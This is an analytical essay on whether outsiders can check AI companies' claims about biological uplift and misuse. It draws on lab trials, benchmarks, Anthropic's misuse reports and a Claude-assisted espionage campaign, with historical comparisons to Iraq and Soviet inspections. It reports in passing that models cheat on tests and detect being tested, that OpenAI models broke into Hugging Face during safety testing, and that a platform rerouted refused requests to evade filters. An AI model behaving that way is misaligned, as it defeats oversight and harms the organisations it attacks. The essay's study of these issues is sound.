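CAISI's published work has the same gap. It put sensitive biology questions to GLM-5.2 and found that the model answered more of them, and in more detail, than American models did. But CAISI noted that this test assesses "compliance and detail, not accuracy". A model that gave wrong answers would look as dangerous as one that gave correct ones, so the result reflects the model's safeguards. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the two institutes' joint test of a Chinese model released in July, covered only hacking.

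SecureBio has gone further in testing models as agents, meaning systems that use software tools to carry out a task in many steps. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) gave agents three tasks: programming a laboratory robot, designing DNA fragments, and getting past the screening of DNA orders. Every agent tested beat the median human expert on all three. SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* describes the experts as biologists with PhDs who could also code, and reports more mixed results on tasks that needed biological creativity.

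Liu and colleagues also ran some of the robot programs. In three laboratory experiments, programs written by OpenAI's o4-mini-high made the robot assemble DNA with the expected sequence. The robot does the pipetting, so a novice with access to one might avoid some of the difficulties that Active Site's participants had.

### Why good answers did not produce better laboratory work

Zhang's and Hong's participants used several of the same models, so differences in technology probably don't explain why one group of novices gained so much and the other so little. The results more likely differ because answering a question about a failed experiment is not the same task as noticing, alone in a laboratory, that the experiment has failed.

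Experts write benchmark questions and include the relevant facts in the correct terms, but a novice may not know which facts matter. Hong and colleagues suggest that their participants also could not tell when an answer was wrong. In the DNA task, the models frequently gave incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong supplies. Participants with models placed their first orders for materials sooner than those without, but were no more likely to order the right ones.

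Some skills are also hard to put into words. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because it let them watch someone do the work. Forty per cent of the people with models never uploaded a picture, although the models could have commented on a photograph of their cells. Over the eight weeks, people with models came to see them as less useful, while people without them became more confident that models would have helped.

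*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the research, suggests that people with some training may gain more from AI than complete novices do, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the replies. No published laboratory trial appears to have tested this. Active Site's result therefore gives little reassurance about a trained biologist who lacks one skill, and none about the expert teams covered by Anthropic's higher threshold.

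### What the results mean for the companies' 2025 warnings

Hong and colleagues tested the models that the warnings were about. Claude Opus 4 was available throughout the study, and GPT-5 was available for the last two weeks, from 7 August. The participants were similar to the novices described in both companies' thresholds. The models ran without filters, which made the study a suitable test of claims about what they could do unrestrained.

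Both companies' warnings were precautionary, so refuting them would take evidence that rules out the danger. Active Site's trial ruled out only very large effects. Its upper limit of 2.6 would be well below the fivefold line from Anthropic's own weapon-planning trial, if that line applied to laboratory work. But the result left a doubling quite possible, and the companies' thresholds do not make clear whether a doubling counts as significant help.

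The benchmark results do not prove the warnings right either. By AISI's measure, models had been outperforming biologists with PhDs for more than a year when Active Site's trial began. Yet the group with models did not finish far more often than the group without, which it should have done if high scores translated directly into laboratory skill.

Anthropic's own estimate of uplift is within the range that outsiders found. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists it as 2.53 times for Claude Opus 4, from the planning trial. That is above Hong's best estimate for laboratory tasks and below Zhang's for computer tasks. The three trials measured different things, so the comparison is loose, but it shows no sign that the company exaggerated.

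Forecasts by people who did not work for the companies are better evidence of good faith. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict Active Site's results before they came out: 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions. The median forecast was that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the group with models would finish. The virologists expected 30% and 40%. Independent specialists expected much more from the models than the trial found, so a company that worried about the same thing in 2025 was not going beyond informed opinion.

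The result did not reassure these forecasters much. Before it, their median estimate was a 0.3% chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion in damage. Of the 65 who answered again afterwards, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 did not change it and nine raised it, and the median fell to 0.2%.

These results support the precautions that Anthropic and OpenAI took in 2025. They are also evidence against the claim that chatbots had already made virology easy for amateurs by then, and against the claim that Active Site shows there was never anything to worry about.

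### Results about last year's models

Hong and colleagues published on 18 February 2026, nine months after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4. By then Anthropic was already selling Opus 4.6. The other published tests are similarly behind:

| Test | Published | Models covered | What it measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | December 2025 | Unnamed, released up to October 2025 | Answers, written instructions and advice on failed experiments |
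| Hong and colleagues | February 2026 | Mid-2025 models, with GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 added in August | Novices' laboratory work |
| Zhang and colleagues | February 2026 | Mid-2025 models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4 | Novices' work on a computer |
| Liu and colleagues | June 2026 | Several agents, with o4-mini-high (April 2025) in the laboratory checks | Agents' work on a computer |
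| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) and American models | Willingness to answer, not accuracy |

Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, explained the delay in a post for METR. A company usually has days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. Active Site's trial took four people more than a year to organise and run, and four new leading models came out while participants were still in the laboratory. Money was a smaller obstacle. The trial cost $1.9 million, less than the $2.9 million he gives for LAB-Bench, a well-known biology benchmark.

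The delay affects reassuring results more than alarming ones. A better model from 2026 can probably help a novice if one from 2025 could, and it might help even if the older one could not. Parry's forecasters expected little change, predicting that 7% of people with models would finish if Active Site repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. But forecasters have often expected gains on benchmarks to come later than they did, and these ones had just learned that they had overestimated the models of 2025.

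Human trials of newer models are small and come from the developers. In *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the developer Reflection described a trial in which novices wrote plans for reconstructing a virus with either its new model, Beam, or Kimi K3. Reflection acknowledged that the sample was small, that one participant's result was an outlier and that the findings were not statistically significant, but still concluded that neither model offered novices "material bio uplift". The trial doesn't support that conclusion, because an inconclusive comparison of two models can't show whether either of them helps. It would have been more accurate for Reflection to write that it did not know. The company said it was in the early stages of laboratory trials for more capable models.

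NIST, the government agency that houses the American testing centre (now called CAISSI), is taking comments until 22 February 2027 on draft practices for studies that measure uplift.

Righetti proposes running a large trial about twice a year, with several models at once, and using the results to check whether benchmarks are still a good guide. Most of the cost of a trial is fixed, so adding another model costs little. Between trials, companies would keep using benchmarks for each release. He also proposes that companies build their safeguards before a trial shows that they need them, because good filters take months to develop.

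He acknowledged that the plan works only where a company can reverse its decision. If a trial found in March that a model released in January was dangerous, Anthropic or OpenAI could tighten the filters the same week. The developer of an open-weight model could not, because people would already have downloaded it.

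## What can outsiders not re-test, and is that like a hidden weapons programme?

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can't take them back or stop anyone from testing them. Anthropic and OpenAI keep the weights of their best models private, so they decide which version outsiders can test, when, and how thoroughly. Even complete access to a model would not help outsiders check a claim about its misuse.

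### Tests that need the company's help

Outsiders can test a model before its release only if the developer invites them. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported that some testers now get days instead of weeks with a new model, and often share a single connection with a usage cap. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that because companies grant this access voluntarily, "you have to stay on their good side". That gives testers a reason to soften their criticism, though METR published its complaints about Anthropic's staff survey.

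Caps on the number of tries matter most when a model does something dangerous only occasionally. If it gives a usable dangerous answer once in 1,000 tries, a tester limited to 500 tries has about a 39% chance of seeing one, and would need about 3,000 tries for a 95% chance. An attacker with months and several accounts can make many more tries than a capped tester.

Some models never reach outside testers because the company uses them only internally. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing company Apollo Research, argues that outside testing should start during training because a misaligned model could do harm even then. His argument is weaker for the biological risks discussed here, because a model that only employees can use can't help a novice elsewhere unless someone steals it.

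Anyone can pay to use a model after its release, but the paid version has filters that can block testers or mislead them. When Fable 5 launched, it passed biology questions to the older Opus 5, so a tester who asked it about virology would have been measuring Opus 5. Fortune (2026) described a backlash that June over limits Anthropic had put on Fable 5 for AI researchers. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, complained that the company had done this in an "under the table fashion". Those limits did not concern biology, and Anthropic reportedly made them visible later, but a tester who doesn't know about such a limit will mistake a restricted model for a weak one. Testers need a version without safeguards to avoid this, and only the developer can supply it.

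Developers also retire old models, and nobody can then repeat a disputed test on them. Anthropic has already phased out Claude Sonnet 4, which one of the scientists described in its September 2026 misuse report had been using.

Companies keep some test questions secret because the questions would help an attacker. Testers keep others secret so that developers can't train their models on the answers. Ho and Berg noted in their review for Epoch AI that the Virology Capabilities Test uses questions its creators meant to be impossible to find online. Independent scientists also withhold material. Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gave a reporter several alarming chatbot conversations but kept back others that he thought too dangerous to share, according to Dance, in *A.I. Bots Told Scientists How to Make Biological Weapons*. So a company's secrecy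 about its questions doesn't necessarily mean that its test is poor. Outsiders can write their own questions, but if they get a different result, nobody can tell whether the company's claim was wrong or the two tests measured different things.

Governments are better placed than anyone to handle dangerous questions and unfiltered models. But the British and American institutes have published almost nothing about the biological abilities of named models, and they too depend on the companies' consent. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) described the American arrangement as voluntary consultation between companies and federal officials. When a government institute publishes nothing about a model's biological abilities, the public can't tell whether the institute found no danger, found one, or did not look.

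Publishing a model's weights removes some of these limits:

| Limit | Do open weights remove it? |
|---|---|
| The model is unreleased | No, because testers have to wait for the weights too |
| Filters block or divert questions | Yes, since a tester runs the model without the company's filters and can train away its refusals |
| The company caps usage | Yes, though the tester has to pay for the computers |
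| The company retires the model | Yes, if somebody keeps a copy |
| The test questions are secret | No |
| Governments withhold their results | No, but others can run their own tests |
| The model recognises that it is being tested | No |

The last limit also affects the company's own tests. Chan told Axios that models increasingly cheat on tests and learn to detect them, so testers can't be sure how a model would behave with a real user.

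Publishing a model's weights gives attackers the same freedom as testers, so few people would ask Anthropic to publish Mythos to settle an argument about it. Outsiders can test an open-weight model of similar ability as a rough substitute. If that model gave novices no help in a laboratory, the result would cast some doubt on a warning about a comparable closed model, though the two might differ in biology even if they scored the same on other subjects.

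### Safeguards that outsiders see only in part

Anyone with an account can try to get past a model's public filters, but that would not have revealed that Anthropic's bioweapon filters were off for its contractors. The filters on the public product worked throughout. The Next Web explained that a setting meant for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging for the contractors.

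When Anthropic discovered the lapse, it had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message people sent during the affected period. The model flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and another 378 came from people deliberately testing the safeguards. Employees read the remaining 62, along with 30 of the deliberate tests, and found no clearly concerning misuse. This seems a sensible way to search, but outsiders can't repeat it or find out how many dangerous conversations Sonnet 5 missed.

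A company can let a reviewer see private evidence without publishing it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists what METR received when it first reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report: five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR also tried to mark each conclusion that relied on private evidence. Readers still have to trust METR, but unlike Anthropic, METR doesn't sell the model. No outsider has published a comparable review of Anthropic's evidence about biological misuse.

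### The September 2026 misuse report

Anthropic published that evidence in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026. Most of the document concerns hacking, fraud, surveillance and conventional weapons. The biology section describes five cases, none of which involved Fable or Mythos. Anthropic believed that no private company had published anything like them before.

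| Subject | What Anthropic saw | What it concluded | What its filters did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus | A grant application to make the virus spread better and evade immunity, with the work planned at a military institute | The research had probably gone beyond a proposal | Blocked the application |
| Bird flu | Thousands of messages over several weeks, on planning experiments, analysing data and writing up work on the virus's adaptation to mammals | Claude's help was mainly clerical, and the group probably had samples of the virus | Confined the user to weak models |
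| Orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox | A complete grant application, which Claude drafted in about an hour | The findings could help someone weaken a virus or strengthen one | Allowed it, because the stated aim was to weaken the virus |
| Animal venoms | A catalogue of toxins and a system for designing new ones, with painkillers as a stated goal | The same work could produce paralysing agents | Mostly allowed it |
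| Other toxins | Computer redesign of toxins for a national programme, and an instruction to keep their identities vague in progress reports | The work could lead to medicines or toxic agents | Mostly allowed it |

In the chikungunya case, Anthropic saw only part of the science. The application came through a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic does not sell Claude. The platform disguised its traffic as American and used a service that kept no record of the content. Anthropic learned about the platform largely through its developers, who were using other accounts to build it. They had set it up to send requests to a competitor's model when Claude would refuse them. Anthropic banned the accounts in May, but the operator was back within days. Claude later helped edit papers from the chikungunya research, and Anthropic inferred from them that the work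 had continued.

Anthropic's conclusions about bird flu are harder to reconcile. It wrote that all its evidence pointed to a research plan "in its very early phases", but also that the case showed that "active wet-lab research programs" were developing the know-how and materials for dangerous pathogens. It based the second conclusion partly on labels in the user's data, which suggested that the group had virus samples. Both conclusions could be true, because a laboratory can have samples and still be at an early stage of a new project, but the second sounds stronger than the evidence Anthropic described.

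Anthropic said it was withholding the names of the institutions, their countries, and the specific agents and techniques, though it named some of the viruses. It explained that the users were working scientists who could be harmed if named, and wrote, "We do not assert that they intended harm." It banned the accounts in the venom and toxin cases for using Claude from a prohibited region, which it could establish without knowing what the research was for.

 

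Anthropic gave a historical reason for worrying about research that looks innocent. Biopreparat, the Soviet organisation behind much of the secret programme, employed thousands of scientists, most of whom thought their work was basic or defensive. A chatbot's user might likewise sincerely describe a project as medical and be wrong. The warning against being reassured by innocent-looking work is fair, but it would also be a mistake to treat such work as evidence of a weapons programme. American analysts made that mistake in 2002, when they took the failure to find Iraq's mobile plants as a sign that Iraq had hidden them well.

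In Anthropic's view, the cases showed that state-linked scientists routinely evaded its controls to do research that could also serve weapons, but did not show that an attack aided by Claude was imminent. Anthropic had also searched 30 days of activity linked to what it called adversarial state institutions and found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

It concluded that "the only safe way to serve frontier biological capabilities" was to offer them to trusted users, while checking accounts and institutions and storing some data. The orthopoxvirus, venom and toxin cases support this, because a filter could not have determined the purpose from the requests. But the conclusion also suits a company that already runs such a programme and whose customers dislike having their data stored.

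### How others read the five cases

Some news coverage made stronger claims than Anthropic did. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons* said researchers had used the models "to develop biological weapons", which Anthropic had not claimed. McPhillips's *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* described all 35 research efforts as potentially concerning. It also quoted Anthropic's line that sophisticated attacks no longer need sophisticated attackers, which came from the section on hacking.

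Andrew Weber, a former assistant secretary of defense who read Anthropic's document before publication, called the cases "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using AI, according to Volz in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. Susan Monarez, a microbiologist who briefly ran the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, thought the cases supported concerns that bad actors were covertly using AI to improve their chances of building dangerous pathogens. Volz reported that both had reviewed the document but did not say that they had seen the account records behind it. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, was more careful than either of them. He told Volz that the company did not know whether anyone meant to turn the chikungunya research into a weapon.

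Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, was more sceptical. He told Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, that nobody could tell from the cases what connection, if any, the research had to a state weapons programme. The pathogens cause disease naturally in various parts of the world, so studying them is not suspicious in itself, and the American military also funds research on infectious diseases. To judge a case, he would want to see the scientist's publications, the institution's affiliations, the funding, and other evidence that the country had a weapons programme. Anthropic withheld the names, which protects people who may be innocent but prevents outsiders from making these checks.

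Koblentz also thought that evading Anthropic's controls could indicate either secrecy or an ordinary wish to use the best tools. The ordinary explanation deserves a lot of weight. Scientists in a blocked country have to evade the controls to use Claude at all, whether they are working on a vaccine or a weapon. Suppose 5% of the laboratories doing so serve a weapons programme. Learning that one of them evaded the controls leaves the figure at 5%. Hiding the names of toxins in a progress report tells a reader somewhat more. If weapons laboratories do that twice as often as others, the figure rises to about 9.5%. (These numbers are invented.)

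*AI has been misused for biological weapons research, surveillance and cyber attacks* (Combs, 2026) quotes a blunter objection from a user of the social network X, who complained that Anthropic "says more stuff that cannot be verified". Outsiders largely can't verify the biology cases, but that doesn't make them false. Anthropic also admitted that its filters let some of the work through and that the operator it banned soon returned, which one would not expect in an advertisement.

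### The November 2025 cyberattack

Security researchers had made similar complaints ten months earlier. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations and had broken into a few. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80–90% of the work. The next day it corrected the speed of the attack from "thousands of requests per second" to thousands of requests in all, often several per second.

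The Star's *Anthropic says Chinese hackers used its AI in online attack* (2025) pointed out that Anthropic did not disclose how it had noticed the attack, how it had identified the group, or who the targets were. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman objected to "accusations made without evidence". Anthropic's full report also left out indicators of compromise, the technical traces, such as internet addresses and file signatures, that let other organisations check whether the same hackers have attacked them. *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* explained that other possible victims therefore could not check.

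The Stack contrasted this with a report from that October by the security firm Volexity, which gave such details about hackers Volexity believed were linked to China and using AI. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of using "dubious studies" to get open-source models regulated out of existence. Like Sacks, he was inferring Anthropic's motive, and Meta published open-weight models.

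Klein answered some of the criticism in CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. He said Anthropic had shared indicators privately with companies and research laboratories. It had linked the hackers to China partly because their infrastructure, behaviour and targets resembled those of earlier Chinese groups, and because they worked office hours and apparently stopped for a Chinese holiday, though he could not reveal everything. He also said that people had built the system that directed Claude, and that this was the hardest part. Anthropic's description of an attack "without substantial human intervention" was therefore a generous summary of its own evidence, though it had published enough detail for readers to notice.

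Outsiders can eventually test whether a model could have done what a misuse claim describes, but not whether a particular person used it that way. In 2026 OpenAI's models broke into the AI company Hugging Face on their own during safety testing, Axios reported. This makes Anthropic's story more plausible and weakens the case of sceptics who had doubted that AI agents could do such work. One of them, Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, refused to believe that attackers could get models to do things nobody else could, according to TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked*. But the Hugging Face break-in can't show who attacked the 30 organisations.

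Hacking claims are still easier to corroborate than biological ones, because an attack leaves traces on other people's computers. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic published web domains and other identifiers for some of its fraud and hacking cases. Microsoft had separately described one method that Anthropic attributed to Russian spies. A grant application, by contrast, leaves no traces with a victim. The competitor that received the chikungunya platform's rejected questions might be able to confirm part of that case, but Anthropic did not name that competitor.

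### Inspectors in Iraq and visitors to Soviet laboratories

Outsiders have sometimes been able to check secret claims about states. They usually had a harder job than someone testing a chatbot, but more authority than anyone has used to examine Anthropic's records. UN inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 after four years away and carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites before leaving in March 2003. Three days after Powell's speech to the Security Council, they searched the site Curveball had described, and their samples tested negative for biological agents.

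UN inspectors could not rule out a mobile weapons plant somewhere in a country as large as Iraq. They also could not confirm Iraq's statement that it had destroyed its old anthrax, because Iraq's records were incomplete. And they needed extraordinary help to get in. Iraq admitted them under a Security Council resolution while American troops were gathering nearby.

The visits to Soviet sites depended more on the hosts' goodwill. In January 1991 American and British specialists toured four institutes that Moscow described as civilian. Their hosts restricted what they could see and denied that the work was offensive. At Vector, a virus institute in Siberia, an employee mentioned work on smallpox, but senior staff then denied it. The visitors left more convinced that Pasechnik had been telling the truth, but the public heard little about it. The three governments' 1992 agreement led to more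 visits to non-military sites. Talks about the Russian military laboratories failed, and Western inspectors never entered them.

The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, so there is no permanent system for such checks. Negotiators spent more than six years drafting an inspection protocol before the United States rejected it in July 2001. American officials argued that inspections would miss cheats and expose biodefence work and companies' trade secrets. AI companies also cite security and commercial secrecy when they limit outside testing, and the objection is partly right in both cases.

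### Who can check which claim

The claims fall roughly in this order, from the easiest to check to the hardest:

| Claim | Who can check it | How soon | With whose permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| What an open-weight model can do | Anyone with suitable computers | Days for a benchmark, a year or more for a laboratory trial | Nobody's |
| Whether a model's public filters work | Anyone with an account | Days or weeks | The company's, through its terms of use |
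| What a commercial model can do without filters | Testers who receive that version | Weeks, or a year or more for a laboratory trial | The company's |
| What an unreleased model can do | Invited testers | Often days before release, or never | The company's |
| Whether protections work inside the company | Employees and invited reviewers | Often months later | The company's |
| Whether a state is making weapons at a known site | Inspectors or invited visitors | Months or years | The accused state's, sometimes under threat |
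| What particular users did with a model | The company, and anyone it shows the records to | No outside check of the biology cases is public | The company's, unless a court or government compels it |
| What a user or a state intended | Usually nobody without an insider or a confession | Years, if ever | The insider's or the state's |

Models that people can download or buy are therefore very different from a hidden programme when it comes to checking capability claims. Separate testers can put the same question to the same model, but outsiders could not test Vector independently in this way. The difference is much smaller for unreleased models and internal safeguards. In those cases, even if the company has nothing to hide, it chooses what visitors see and for how long, somewhat as the Soviet hosts did in 1991.

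For misuse claims, the contrast is reversed. In early 2003, the public could learn more about Iraq's alleged mobile plants than it can now learn about the five biology cases. This was because inspectors knew which country and site to examine, and they reported openly to the Security Council.

However, this obstacle is easier to remove than the one in Iraq. The US government could not open an Iraqi laboratory to outsiders, because Iraq controlled the building. Anthropic already holds the records behind its accusations. It could show them in confidence to a sceptic such as Koblentz, including the scientists' names, and let him publish whether he agreed.
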